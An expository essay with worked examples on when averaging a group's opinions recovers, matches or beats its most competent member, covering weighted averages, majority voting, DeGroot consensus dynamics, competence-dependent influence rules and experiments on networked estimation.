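# When does averaging opinions recover the view of a group's most competent member?

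## What it means for a group to match its most competent member

Groups often settle a question by averaging their members' opinions. Sports juries average scores, forecasters average predictions, and a committee that splits the difference between two positions is also averaging. The members are seldom equally competent on the question, so the average mixes the most competent member's view with the views of people who know less. Researchers in statistics, economics, psychology and philosophy have asked when averaging nonetheless leads to the most competent member's view, when the result is as accurate as that view, and when it is more accurate. A small example shows how these questions differ.

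Three biologists, Ruth, Omar and Lena, each estimate the number of seals in a colony, and the group reports the mean of their estimates. Over many counts, each biologist's errors average out to zero. Their errors are also independent, so knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's. Ruth's typical error is 10 seals, while Omar's and Lena's are 20 each. Is Ruth's estimate alone typically more accurate than the mean?

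Over the long run it would make no difference. Seeing why takes a few definitions. An *opinion* is whatever a member submits, here a number. The *plain average* counts every opinion equally. A *weighted average* multiplies each opinion by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the plain average of three people is the case where each weight is one third. "Typical error" means the standard deviation, the square root of the *variance*. For someone who doesn't lean high or low, the variance is the long-run average of the squared error. Ruth's variance is 100, and Omar's and Lena's are 400 each. *Competence* is how reliable a member is, which for estimates means a small typical error. Klein and Sprenger (2015), in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, also use the word for the precision with which a member estimates the true value. Variance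 is a good measure of accuracy only for members who don't lean. If Ruth always counted thirty seals too many, her figures could cluster tightly, giving her a small variance, and still be bad estimates.

The accuracy of any weighted average now follows in a few steps. Write e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the three errors and c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the weights. The group's error is c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + c₃e₃. Squaring it gives three squares, such as c₁²e₁², and three cross-products, such as 2c₁c₂e₁e₂. Over many counts each cross-product averages to zero, because the errors are independent and centred on zero. Only the squares survive, so the group's variance is

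c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + c₃²σ₃²,

where σ₁ is the first member's typical error, and so on. With every weight at one third this comes to (100 + 400 + 400)/9 = 100, exactly Ruth's own variance. Omar and Lena bring in large errors, but each error enters at a third of its size and therefore at a ninth of its square, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, give this cancelling of unrelated errors as the basic statistical reason for pooling opinions at all.

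### Recovering, matching and beating

So the group is as accurate as Ruth, but its estimate usually differs from hers. Suppose there are 500 seals, and Ruth says 508, Omar 470 and Lena 525. The mean is 501, much closer than Ruth's estimate. On another day, again with 500 seals, they say 497, 530 and 515. The mean is now 514, much further off than Ruth's estimate. The gap between the group's estimate and Ruth's has a variance of (4 × 100 + 400 + 400)/9, or about 133, so a typical gap is between 11 and 12 seals. That is larger than the typical error of either the group or Ruth. If the errors follow the bell curve, the group is closer to the truth than Ruth half the time.

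The *best member* of a group is the one with the highest competence. A group *recovers* the best member's opinion when its final opinion equals the best member's initial opinion. It *matches* the best member when it is equally accurate on average, even if its final opinion differs from that member's initial one, as it does for the biologists. It *beats* the best member when it is more accurate on average.

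A group that always recovers its best member's opinion also matches that member's accuracy, so it can never beat it. To do better, the group must sometimes disagree with that member. A group with fixed weights recovers the best member's opinion every time only if that member's weight is 1 and everybody else's is 0. The plain average equals Ruth's figure only when Omar's and Lena's figures are equally far from it on opposite sides. Beating her is much easier. Weights of two thirds for Ruth and one sixth for each of the others reduce the variance to about 67. But disagreeing with Ruth doesn't guarantee better accuracy. If Omar and Lena have typical errors of 30, the plain average has a variance of 211, more than twice Ruth's.

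To recover Ruth's opinion deliberately, someone must also know that she is the best counter, whereas the plain average can match her opinion without anyone knowing which of the three is best. The average works here because the numbers happen to be right for it, but a group that cannot rank its members usually cannot tell whether its numbers are right.

A group's best member is often not the person who turns out to be closest on a given occasion. With bell-curve errors, Ruth comes closest of the three only about 54 per cent of the time. The most famous result about averaging concerns the closest guesser. Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, collected the entries to a competition to guess the weight of an ox and, as Bang and Frith retell it, showed that their average was closer to the truth than the winning entry. The winner is a harsher standard than the best member, because the judges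 pick the winner once they know the ox's weight. A group that knows who its best member is can adopt that member's opinion in advance, but it cannot do the same with the winner's, so the best member is the more useful standard for choosing a rule.

### Yes-or-no questions

Some questions, unlike how many seals there are, have only two possible answers, such as whether a patient has a disease. Each member then votes yes (+1) or no (−1), and the sign of the average gives the group's answer. This is majority rule if the votes have equal weight and a weighted vote if they do not.

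Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, define a member's competence as the probability of picking the better of two options. Their work belongs to a line of research that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, cover both choices and estimates by describing experts as the members whose opinions coincide with the truth more often or contain the smallest error. Both definitions are based on accuracy and don't mention rank, confidence or the respect of colleagues.

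Shapley and Grofman give three replies to the doubt that such a probability exists for the questions real committees face. In many settings, such as multiple-choice exams or predictions of whether gold will rise tomorrow, a track record measures competence directly. Where nobody has a track record, the members can rate one another, and a repeated calculation can merge the ratings into a single score. Where there is no correct answer, "correct" can mean the choice that the majority of an infinitely large electorate would make. I think only the first reply provides what the theory needs. Mutual ratings measure reputation, which may not match reliability, and agreement with an imaginary electorate shows who best represents the public rather than who is right.

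A majority vote can match the accuracy of a group's best member without recovering that member's view, just as an averaged estimate can. Suppose three doctors judge independently and are right 90, 75 and 75 per cent of the time. The majority is right if the best doctor is right and at least one colleague agrees (probability 0.9 × 0.9375), or if the best doctor is wrong and both colleagues are right (0.1 × 0.5625). These probabilities sum to exactly 0.90, the best doctor's own accuracy. Yet the majority overrules the best doctor in 11.25 per cent of cases, and half of those reversals are mistakes.

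The majority shares the best doctor's verdict nearly nine times in ten because there are only two verdicts to choose from, whereas the biologists' seal count almost never equals Ruth's figure. Agreement with the best member is therefore weak evidence about how a voting group reaches its verdict, since a high rate can come from deference or from several fairly good voters who often agree anyway. Real groups can also beat their best member. Bang and Frith cite studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis in which the majority verdict of independent doctors was more accurate than the best individual's.

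### Two meanings of "optimal"

Much of the literature asks whether a group's decision, or the rule behind it, is "optimal". The word can mean either that the group recovers its most competent member's opinion or that the group is right.

*Microscopic modeling and analysis of collective decision making* (Vellucci and Zanella, 2017) defines a group's decision as optimal if it matches the opinion of the most competent member. In the paper's model, people influence one another over time, and each has a competence score x and an opinion w between −1 and 1, where the two ends stand for opposite decisions. The collective decision is the mean of all the opinions, so it is optimal if that mean equals the opinion of the person with the highest x. The definition does not refer to a correct answer.

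Others judge the group against the truth. In *Between the expert and majority rules*, Berend and Sapir (2002) call a decision rule optimal if it maximises the probability that the group chooses correctly, and Shapley and Grofman also look for the rule that does this. For estimates, Klein and Sprenger use the corresponding standard, the smallest average squared error.

Both meanings can appear in one line of work. Vellucci and Zanella remark that their definition differs from the one in an earlier paper they wrote with Lorenzo Pareschi, *Kinetic models of collective decision-making in the presence of equality bias* (2016). In the earlier paper's model, the correct choice is fixed from outside at −1 or +1, and a term pulls people towards it at a rate that depends on their competence. In one set of simulations, the three researchers switch this pull off and start the competent people near −1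 and the less competent near +1. They still describe some of the outcomes as suboptimal, by comparison with a run in which the more competent party prevails. With the pull off, nothing in the simulation makes −1 the right answer, so "suboptimal" can only mean "far from where the competent people would have taken the group".

Proving that a group fails to reach its best member's opinion does not prove that the group is less accurate than that member. Showing lower accuracy requires a separate argument about how errors combine. On the day the biologists reported 501, their decision was suboptimal by the standard of agreement, since Ruth had said 508, but it was seven seals closer to the truth than her figure. A group that adopts Ruth's figure every day is optimal by that standard, although the two-thirds weighting would give it smaller errors.

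The agreement standard is still useful because many questions are answered only long after the decision, or never. Without an answer, nobody can compute the group's error, but they can measure its distance from the most competent member's opinion right away. In a model that has no true answer, agreement is almost the only standard available. But it is a good proxy for accuracy only when following the most competent member is close to the most accurate thing the group could do.

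A group sometimes matches its most competent member by letting that member decide and ignoring the rest. Voting theory calls such a rule a dictatorship. Martini and Sprenger distinguish two ways of judging it. Social standards concern whether the group took every opinion into account, whether all members can accept the result, and whether they consented to the procedure. A dictatorship usually fails these standards. The epistemic standard concerns only how well the rule finds the truth, and they write that a dictatorship may be acceptable by this standard if the member in charge is by far the most competent.

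Whether ignoring a member's vote harms that member depends on what the members disagree about. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) considers people who have identical objectives but different abilities to identify the right course of action. One of its examples is a firm managed by the heads of production, marketing and personnel. If all three want the same thing for the firm, a manager whose vote is ignored loses no protection for their interests, and gains if the decision is better. But when citizens want different things from a government, ignoring a citizen's vote takes away their say over whose wishes prevail, and the ruler's competence does not make up for that.

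Even among people with a common goal, it is often hard to find out who the best member is, and Martini and Sprenger count this among the reasons for equal weights. When the group does know, following the best member's vote can be optimal even if that member is not the best "by far". Shapley and Grofman give the example of three independent voters who are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote among them is right 67.3 per cent of the time, and no way of combining the votes does better than the 70 per cent that the strongest voter achieves alone. When members make estimates instead of voting, giving the others at least a little weight always makes the group more accurate than relying on the best member alone, however far behind they are, as long as they are unbiased and their errors are independent of the best member's.

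## Where a group that keeps averaging ends up

The weights so far came from outside the group, and the group averaged only once. When people talk a question over, they choose their own weights and revise their opinions several times. A member's *final weight* is the share of that member's starting opinion in the group's final opinion, and it then depends on who listens to whom.

The social psychologist John French described a version of the standard model of this process in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it in 1974. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), French wanted to model social power, meaning one person's ability to control what a group does, more than agreement. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) describes DeGroot's contribution as applying to people some standard results about Markov processes, which are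 systems that move at random from state to state.

In DeGroot's model, member i gives member j a fixed weight wᵢⱼ, which may be zero. Members can also give weight to their own opinions, and the weights each member gives sum to 1. In every round, all members simultaneously replace their opinions with the weighted mean of the opinions they listen to. If W is the matrix of weights, with one row per listener, and y(t) is the column of opinions after t rounds, then

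y(t + 1) = W y(t), and so y(t) = Wᵗ y(0).

Suppose the three biologists start with their opinions from the day when Ruth said 508, Omar 470 and Lena 525. Ruth listens only to herself, Omar gives half his weight to Ruth and half to himself, and Lena gives half hers to Omar and half to herself. The rows of W are then (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the opinions change as follows.

| Round | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
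|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 508 | 470 | 525 |
| 1 | 508 | 489 | 497.5 |
| 2 | 508 | 498.5 | 493.3 |
| 3 | 508 | 503.3 | 495.9 |
| 10 | 508 | 508.0 | 507.6 |

The gap between Omar's estimate and Ruth's halves in every round. Lena never hears from Ruth, and Omar's low estimate at first pulls hers from 17 seals above Ruth's to almost 15 below. But Lena's estimate follows Omar's and his follows Ruth's, so all three end at 508.

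### Computing the final weights

Repeated averaging does not always produce agreement. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give the simplest example, in which two people each adopt the other's opinion and so swap opinions forever. If everybody listens to everybody else, directly or through others, the group will reach agreement as long as at least one member keeps some weight on their own opinion. More generally, such a group always reaches agreement if and only if the lengths of the loops in its listening network have no common divisor greater than 1.

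In other groups, some members never hear from some others, even indirectly. These groups contain *closed groups*, sets of people who listen only to one another. Each smallest closed group (one with no smaller closed group inside it) settles on its own consensus unless its members cycle, and everyone outside these groups ends at a mixture of those consensuses. The whole group therefore reaches agreement from every starting point only if it contains exactly one smallest closed group, whose members do not cycle. Anyone outside that closed group has a final weight of zero.

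When a consensus exists, it is a fixed weighted average of the starting opinions. Write the final weights as a row s. A group that started one round later would end in the same place, so applying s to the opinions after one round must give the same number as applying it to the starting opinions. That is, sWy = sy for every possible y, and therefore

s = sW.

s is a left eigenvector of W for the eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries sum to 1. Each member's final weight is the sum, over everyone who listens to that member, of the listener's final weight times the weight the listener gives the member. A member therefore gains more influence from being heard by influential people than from being heard by people whom everyone ignores.

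Now let Ruth give Omar a weight of 0.1 and keep 0.9 for herself. The equations become

s(Ruth) = 0.9 s(Ruth) + 0.5 s(Omar)

s(Omar) = 0.1 s(Ruth) + 0.5 s(Omar) + 0.5 s(Lena)

s(Lena) = 0.5 s(Lena).

The last equation makes Lena's final weight zero, and the first makes Omar's a fifth of Ruth's. Since the weights sum to 1, Ruth has 5/6 and Omar 1/6, and the group ends at about 501.7 instead of 508. For a large group, a computer can raise W to a high power rather than solve the equations. Every row of the result is close to s.

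If Ruth listens a little to Omar, the group no longer settles on her original opinion, but its consensus is more accurate. With typical errors of 10 for Ruth and 20 for Omar, the consensus has a variance of (25/36) × 100 + (1/36) × 400, or about 81, compared with 100 for Ruth alone.

If influence is symmetric, meaning that any two members give each other the same weight, the group ends at the plain average of its initial opinions. The weights each member gives sum to 1, so by symmetry the weights each member receives, including the one from themselves, also sum to 1. Each old opinion therefore counts exactly once in the total of the new opinions, so neither the total nor the plain average changes. If the group reaches a consensus, it must be that average, which for the biologists is 501.

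Influence can be asymmetric even when all listening is two-way. In a case Golub and Jackson consider, people in a network of two-way links split their weight equally among their neighbours, and each member's final weight is proportional to their number of neighbours. A member with many neighbours gives each one little weight but receives a lot from those with few other neighbours.

### The condition for recovery

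The equation s = sW also shows when a group recovers its best member's opinion from every set of starting opinions. For the biologists, recovery means that s = (1, 0, 0). Multiplying this row by W gives the first row of W, which holds the weights Ruth gives. That row must then be (1, 0, 0), so Ruth must listen to nobody else. Everyone else must listen to her, directly or through others. If Lena did not, she and the people she hears from, directly or through others, would form a closed group without Ruth, and Ruth's opinion could not affect where they settled.

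Together, these two requirements are also sufficient. In a group of n people, a chain of listeners leading to the best member needs at most n − 1 links. The best member's opinion never changes, so after n − 1 rounds every member's opinion includes some share of it. If δ is the smallest of these shares, nobody is further from the best member's opinion than (1 − δ) times the largest original distance. Every further n − 1 rounds shrink the largest distance by at least the same proportion, so it tends to zero.

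This argument doesn't depend on competence. If Ruth and Lena traded places in the network, the group would recover Lena's opinion just as reliably, even though her typical error is twice Ruth's. The model favours the best member only if something links the weights to competence, as the influence rules in the next section do.

If the best member gives any weight to somebody else, that member loses some final weight, so the group no longer recovers their view exactly. It can still come close if the weight given away is small. If Ruth gave Omar a weight of 0.01, her final weight would still be 98 per cent.

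### Large crowds and the truth

Golub and Jackson use the same model to study when a growing crowd reaches the truth. Each member starts with the true value plus an independent error with mean zero, and no error's variance is below a fixed minimum. They prove that the crowd's consensus converges on the truth if and only if the largest final weight shrinks to zero as the crowd grows.

The variance of the consensus is the sum of the terms sᵢ²σᵢ², by the same calculation as for a single weighted average. If no member's variance exceeds V and the largest final weight is m, the variance of the consensus is at most V × m, because the weights sum to 1 and so their squares sum to at most m. The variance therefore approaches zero if m does as the group grows. But if one person's final weight stays above some fixed positive level, at least a fixed share of that person's error remains in the consensus,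 however many people are added.

One of Golub and Jackson's examples has a leader whom everyone hears. If she spreads a tenth of her weight evenly over her followers, and each of them gives half to her and keeps half, her final weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 5/6, however many followers she has. With Ruth as the leader, the consensus would therefore have a typical error of more than 8 seals at any group size. The plain average of 400 people as imprecise as Omar would have a typical error of 1 seal.

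One person can dominate a group's final opinion even if only one other person listens to them directly. In another example, people stand in a line, and each gives most of their weight to the neighbour on the left and the rest to the neighbour on the right. The first person has nobody to the left, so they keep the larger share for their own opinion. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the first person's weight in the final opinion of a long line is close to 8/9.

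The recovery condition requires the best member's final weight to be 1, whereas Golub and Jackson's theorem requires every final weight to approach 0. The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. A crowd that recovers its best member's opinion keeps that member's error, however many people join. If the weights are widely spread instead, the crowd recovers nobody's opinion, but a large enough crowd is more accurate than any of its members. The goals would not conflict if one member knew the truth almost exactly, but the minimum on the variances rules that out. Golub and Jackson allow for such cases in their conclusion, where they write that heavy attention to a few pundits harms learning unless the pundits' information dominates everyone else's.

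The theorem does not help when members share a bias, since averaging leaves their common error in place. It also requires everyone to start with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) shows that when some members start with no opinion, a network that would otherwise pool all the available information may reflect only a fraction of it.

Fixed weights are also hard to defend as good reasoning. They can make sense in the first round, because someone who hears independent estimates with bell-curve errors should weight each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. By the second round, the estimates share some information, and a person who keeps the same weights counts it twice. However, in the simulations of *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), even cooperative truth-seekers who process information perfectly can become less accurate as a group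 when they exchange it freely.

### Experiments on repeated estimation

The largest difference between the model and a real conversation is that people may not average at all. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested the model on 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They first answered alone, then revised their answers twice, each time after seeing the average of their neighbours' answers in a network. More accurate answers earned more money.

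The researchers ran 13 decentralised networks, in which everyone had four neighbours, and 13 centralised ones, in which one randomly chosen person was linked to all the others, who were linked only to that person. In eight control groups, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Every network and control group had 40 members. If everyone keeps the same weight on their own opinion, the number-of-neighbours rule gives the person at the centre of a centralised network half of the final weight, and each of the other 39 people 1/78.

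The table gives the average error of the group's mean before and after the two revisions, in standard deviations of the first answers. For the centralised networks, it separates questions where the central person's first answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth from those where it was on the opposite side.

| Condition | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
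| Centralised, centre towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, centre away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

A central person did not have to be accurate to help the group. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who says 120 is further from the truth than the mean is, but still pulls the mean toward it. Across all questions, the centralised networks did not reliably improve.

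Surprisingly, the error of the mean fell in 12 of the 13 decentralised networks. With four neighbours each and equal weights on their own opinions, the members should have moved towards one another without changing the mean. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to members with larger errors making larger revisions. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that includes the study, reports a correlation of 0.41 between the size of a member's error and the size of their revision. Part of this could arise because inaccurate people tend to start further from their neighbours and so have more reason to move, but the correlation was still 0.25 with that distance held constant.

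Members who move less toward others' opinions have more weight in the group's final opinion. Let α be the weight a member keeps on their own opinion. In a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours and splits the rest of their weight equally among them, solving s = sW gives final weights proportional to 1/(1 − α). A person who keeps 0.8 has twice the final weight of one who keeps 0.6. As one person's α approaches 1, their final weight also approaches 1, so the group approaches the recovery condition if that person is the most competent member. This doesn't require anyone to know who is accurate, as long as more accurate people keep more weight on their own opinions.

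The advantage in the experiment was modest. Becker and colleagues estimate that α was about 0.74 for someone with no error and fell by 0.05 for each unit of error, which they measured on a logarithmic scale for questions about counts. The 1/(1 − α) formula gives someone who was exactly right about a fifth more final weight than someone one unit off. The evidence that accurate people kept more weight on their own answers is also weaker for counts, where the link appears only on the logarithmic scale.

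Still, the decentralised groups in which accurate people changed their answers less tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.71 across 59 group estimates. But in two groups asked what percentage of the umbrellas in a picture were not solid black, the accurate people changed their answers more, and the errors of the group means rose by 0.16 and 0.17. In the centralised networks, the central person's first answer largely determined how the mean moved.

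The experiment does not show what happens when the best member sits at the centre, because the researchers filled that position at random. A best member would have been hard to pick anyway, because a person's errors on different questions were barely correlated (0.042 on average for counts and 0.029 for percentages). The people who gained final weight were those who happened to be close on a particular question.

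DeGroot's rule described most of the individual revisions. More than 80 per cent of new answers lay between the person's previous answer and the neighbours' average, or matched one of the two. The rest moved away from the neighbours' average or overshot it. People also put more weight on their own answers in the second revision (0.74 on average) than in the first (0.63), whereas DeGroot's model keeps the weights fixed. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2025) found that people in laboratory networks under-reacted to new information even when everyone could see everyone else's guesses.

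Clinicians in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* also revised less when they were more accurate. In one task in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six gave three rounds of estimates, and almost all of the gain in accuracy came from the first revision. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

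Such gains for individuals do not show that the group's average improved. In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues reported that estimates within groups of twelve became less diverse, but the groups' collective estimates did not become more accurate. Becker and colleagues reply that an experiment of that size was more likely than not to miss an effect like the one they found, which leaves the older result inconclusive.

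Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, explain how individuals can improve while their group gets worse. Members' average squared error equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the variance of their opinions. When opinions draw together, the variance falls, and that fall can outweigh a rise in the squared error of the mean. They reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers and found that opinions drew together in 90 per cent of the trials. Even the people who were most accurate on other questions were more likely to gain from the exchange than to lose.

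Pilgrim and Becker also show that a group can give its accurate members too much influence. The most accurate person may still be further from the truth than the group's average, and if the group moves too far towards that person, it can pass the truth and end up further from it than when it started.

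## Influence rules that depend on the gap in competence

DeGroot's model does not specify how the weights are set. Pareschi and colleagues, and a year later Vellucci and Zanella, made them depend on competence. In both models, opinions w range from −1 to 1, and each member has a competence score x. An *influence rule* R(xᵢ, xⱼ), with values from 0 to 1, uses the difference between two members' scores to set the rate at which member i moves toward member j.

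Vellucci and Zanella let opinions change continuously. In a group of N members, member i's opinion changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = (1/N) Σⱼ R(xᵢ, xⱼ)(wⱼ − wᵢ).

In Abelson's continuous version of repeated averaging, each member drifts toward everyone else at once, and faster toward distant opinions than toward near ones. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, dates the model to 1967. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* shows that opinions in the model always settle when scores are fixed, so two people cannot keep swapping opinions forever as they can in DeGroot's model.

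Pareschi and two colleagues model people as meeting in pairs instead. At each meeting, each person's opinion moves toward the other's in proportion to that person's own value of R, and a random term represents what they work out alone. The researchers then assume a very large population and calculate how the distribution of opinions and scores changes.

### The rules

The *equal-influence rule* sets R to 1/2 for every pair. Pareschi and colleagues derive it from a pair that settles disagreements by tossing a coin, which gives both opinions the same pull on average. Under the *maximum-competence rule*, R is 1 if the listener is the less competent of the two, 0 if the listener is the more competent, and 1/2 if they are equal. The smooth form of this rule replaces the jump with a curve:

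R(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 1/(1 + exp(c(xᵢ − xⱼ))),

where exp(y) is e to the power y. The *steepness* c sets how sharply influence responds to the competence gap. Vellucci and Zanella also study a reversed rule, which has −c in place of c, so that the more competent member does most of the moving. They call it equality bias.

The table gives the value of R for a listener whose score is 0.75 below, equal to or 0.75 above the other person's.

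| Rule | 0.75 below | Equal | 0.75 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum competence | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smooth, c = 5 | 0.977 | 0.5 | 0.023 |
| Reversed, c = 5 | 0.023 | 0.5 | 0.977 |

All four rules belong to one family. Zero steepness gives equal influence, very large steepness gives the maximum-competence rule, and negative steepness gives the reversed rule.

### Final weights under the smooth rule

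Neither paper derives how much each starting opinion counts in the end. The derivation below is short if competence stays fixed.

Write rᵢⱼ for R(xᵢ, xⱼ), give each member a number sᵢ, and follow the weighted sum of opinions Σ sᵢwᵢ. The influence of i and j on each other changes this sum at a rate proportional to

sᵢrᵢⱼ(wⱼ − wᵢ) + sⱼrⱼᵢ(wᵢ − wⱼ).

The two terms cancel, whatever the opinions are, if sᵢrᵢⱼ = sⱼrⱼᵢ. Under the smooth rule, rᵢⱼ/rⱼᵢ = exp(c(xⱼ − xᵢ)), so the terms cancel for every pair at once if each sᵢ is proportional to exp(cxᵢ). With that choice the weighted sum never changes. Since everyone influences everyone else at least slightly, the group reaches a consensus, and the consensus has to equal the weighted average that the group started with. Member i's final weight is therefore

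exp(cxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cxⱼ).

Under the reversed rule the final weights are proportional to exp(−cxᵢ).

The cancellation happens within each pair, so it also holds when people meet two at a time, as in Pareschi and colleagues' model, if nothing random disturbs their opinions. Who meets whom, how often and in what order doesn't matter, as long as influence runs both ways at each meeting and chains of meetings connect the whole group. A member with many contacts spreads an opinion faster but gains no final weight, because each meeting can also change that member's opinion. In Golub and Jackson's networks, having many neighbours did add final weight.

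### One expert among many

Consider an expert in a group with M other people, all of whom score lower by the same gap. The expert's final weight is

1/(1 + M exp(−c × gap)).

The table shows it for a gap of 0.75.

| Others in the group | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

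With c = 5, the expert moves only 0.023 toward another person for every 0.977 that this person moves toward the expert. In a pair, the other person defers almost totally. But each additional person also pulls the expert slightly, and 43 of them together outweigh the expert's opinion. If the expert starts at −1 and everyone else at +1, a group with 19 others ends at about −0.38, on the expert's side. A group with 99 others ends at about +0.40, even though each person defers to the expert just as much as in the smaller group.

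A steeper rule can compensate for a larger group, and the required steepness c grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. For the expert to keep 99 per cent of the final weight, c has to be about 10 with 19 others, 12 with 99 others and 25 with a million. The smooth rule still only approximates recovery, because recovery requires that the best member not move at all, and the rule never gives the expert all of the weight.

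The maximum-competence rule meets the condition if and only if a single member has the highest score. That member's opinion never changes, and everyone else's moves toward it. The group reaches consensus even though nobody influences the best member, so *Opinion dynamics* is too strict in requiring, for consensus, that every member be able to influence every other, directly or through others. If several members share the highest score, the group converges to the mean of those members' starting opinions, which may not be the opinion of any of them.

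These results depend on the division by N. Vellucci and Zanella mention Motsch and Tadmor's model of flocking animals, which divides by the total influence on each member instead. If the smooth rule did the same, the weights of an expert who gave everybody 0.023 would be scaled up to sum to 1. With c = 5 and 19 others, the expert's final weight would fall from 0.69 to 0.09. Experts therefore have to listen less overall, as well as prefer some people's opinions to others'.

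### Following the best member and being right

Neither model relates a member's score to the typical size of that member's error. The final weights depend only on the product of the steepness c and the gap, so halving every score and doubling c would leave them unchanged. Determining whether a rule makes a group accurate requires adding the members' errors to the model.

Ruth's typical error is 10 seals, and Omar's and Lena's are 20 each. Suppose Ruth scores higher than the other two biologists, whose scores are equal. If k = exp(c × gap) is the ratio of Ruth's final weight to either colleague's, the variance of the group's consensus is (100k² + 800)/(k + 2)².

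| Rule | k | Ruth's final weight | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 1/4 | 0.11 | 159 |
| Equal influence | 1 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Smooth | 4 | 0.67 | 67 |
| Smooth, steeper | 16 | 0.89 | 81 |
| Maximum competence | no limit | 1 | 100 |

The equal-influence rule and the maximum-competence rule are equally accurate here, and every rule of intermediate steepness is more accurate than either. Beyond k = 4, a steeper rule moves the group closer to Ruth's opinion but further from the truth.

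Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, prove that averaging independent, unbiased estimates makes the group as accurate as it can be if and only if the final weights are proportional to the members' precisions (the inverses of their variances). The smooth rule produces these weights if each score is the logarithm of the member's precision and c is 1. It is hard to see why a group would settle on exactly that value of c without knowing how precise its members are.

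Tian and colleagues also find that a group improves on its plain average if accurate members have more final weight, "but not too much" more. If Omar and Lena had typical errors of 15 instead of 20, the plain average would have a variance of 61, and a rule that gave Ruth more than about 5.3 times the weight of each colleague would do worse, even though she would still be the most accurate of the three. However, Tian and colleagues prove that giving less accurate members more weight always makes the group less accurate than its plain average, so the reversed rule does harm at any steepness if the scores rank the members correctly.

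### The two-class theorem

Vellucci and Zanella's main theorem concerns a simpler group of n competent and m less competent members. Members of the same class influence each other with R = 1/2. Under the maximum-competence rule, the less competent members move toward the competent ones with R = 1, and the competent ones ignore them. The reversed rule swaps these roles.

One class listens only to itself, and influence within it is symmetric, so its mean opinion never changes. The other class's opinions gradually move toward that mean. The group therefore converges to the mean of the competent class's starting opinions under the maximum-competence rule, and to the mean of the less competent class's under the reversed rule.

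Vellucci and Zanella write the model as dw/dt = −Lw/(n + m), where the Laplacian matrix L collects the influence rates, and compute the eigenvalues of L. Each eigenvalue λ corresponds to a pattern of disagreement that shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt/(n + m)).

| Pattern | λ, maximum competence | λ, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the competent class | n/2 | m + n/2 |
| Disagreement within the less competent class | n + m/2 | m/2 |
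| Gap between the classes | n | m |
| Full agreement | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvalues also give how long the process takes, which the simple argument leaves out. Under the maximum-competence rule, the gap between the classes closes at the rate n/(n + m), the competent members' share of the group. If half the group is competent, less than 1 per cent of the gap remains after 10 units of time, which is how long Vellucci and Zanella run their simulations. But if there is one expert among 100 people, more than 90 per cent of the gap remains at that point. With the expert at −1 and the others starting at +1, the group's average would still be about +0.79. The rule guarantees recovery only in the limit of endless discussion, and getting close to the view of a lone expert in a large group takes a very long time. The reversed rule works much faster in such a group, since 99 people are influencing one.

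The theorem states that under the reversed rule the collective decision is not optimal, in the sense of agreeing with the most competent member, at any time after the start. The proof derives this from the fact that L has a full set of eigenvectors, without considering the starting opinions, which also matter. If the single competent member starts at 0.2 and three others start at −0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, the mean of the three is also 0.2, so the group's average stays at 0.2 and the decision is always optimal. The theorem needs the extra assumption that the less competent members' mean starting opinion differs from the best member's, which is nearly always true when opinions vary freely.

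It is also somewhat unclear which of the best member's opinions the definition refers to. If it means the current opinion, any group that reaches a consensus has decided optimally, since everyone then shares the best member's view. The theorem makes sense as a criticism of the reversed rule only if the definition means the starting opinion, and Vellucci and Zanella do describe the optimal decision as fixed a priori. But on that reading the maximum-competence rule isn't optimal at any finite time either, unless the classes happen to start with the same mean. The main difference between the rules is the opinion each approaches in the long run.

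A decision that is suboptimal in this sense can still be the more accurate one. If Ruth faced ten people as imprecise as Omar, the reversed rule would take the group to the mean of those ten, which has a variance of 400/10 = 40, compared with Ruth's 100. The plain average of all eleven would have a slightly lower variance, about 34.

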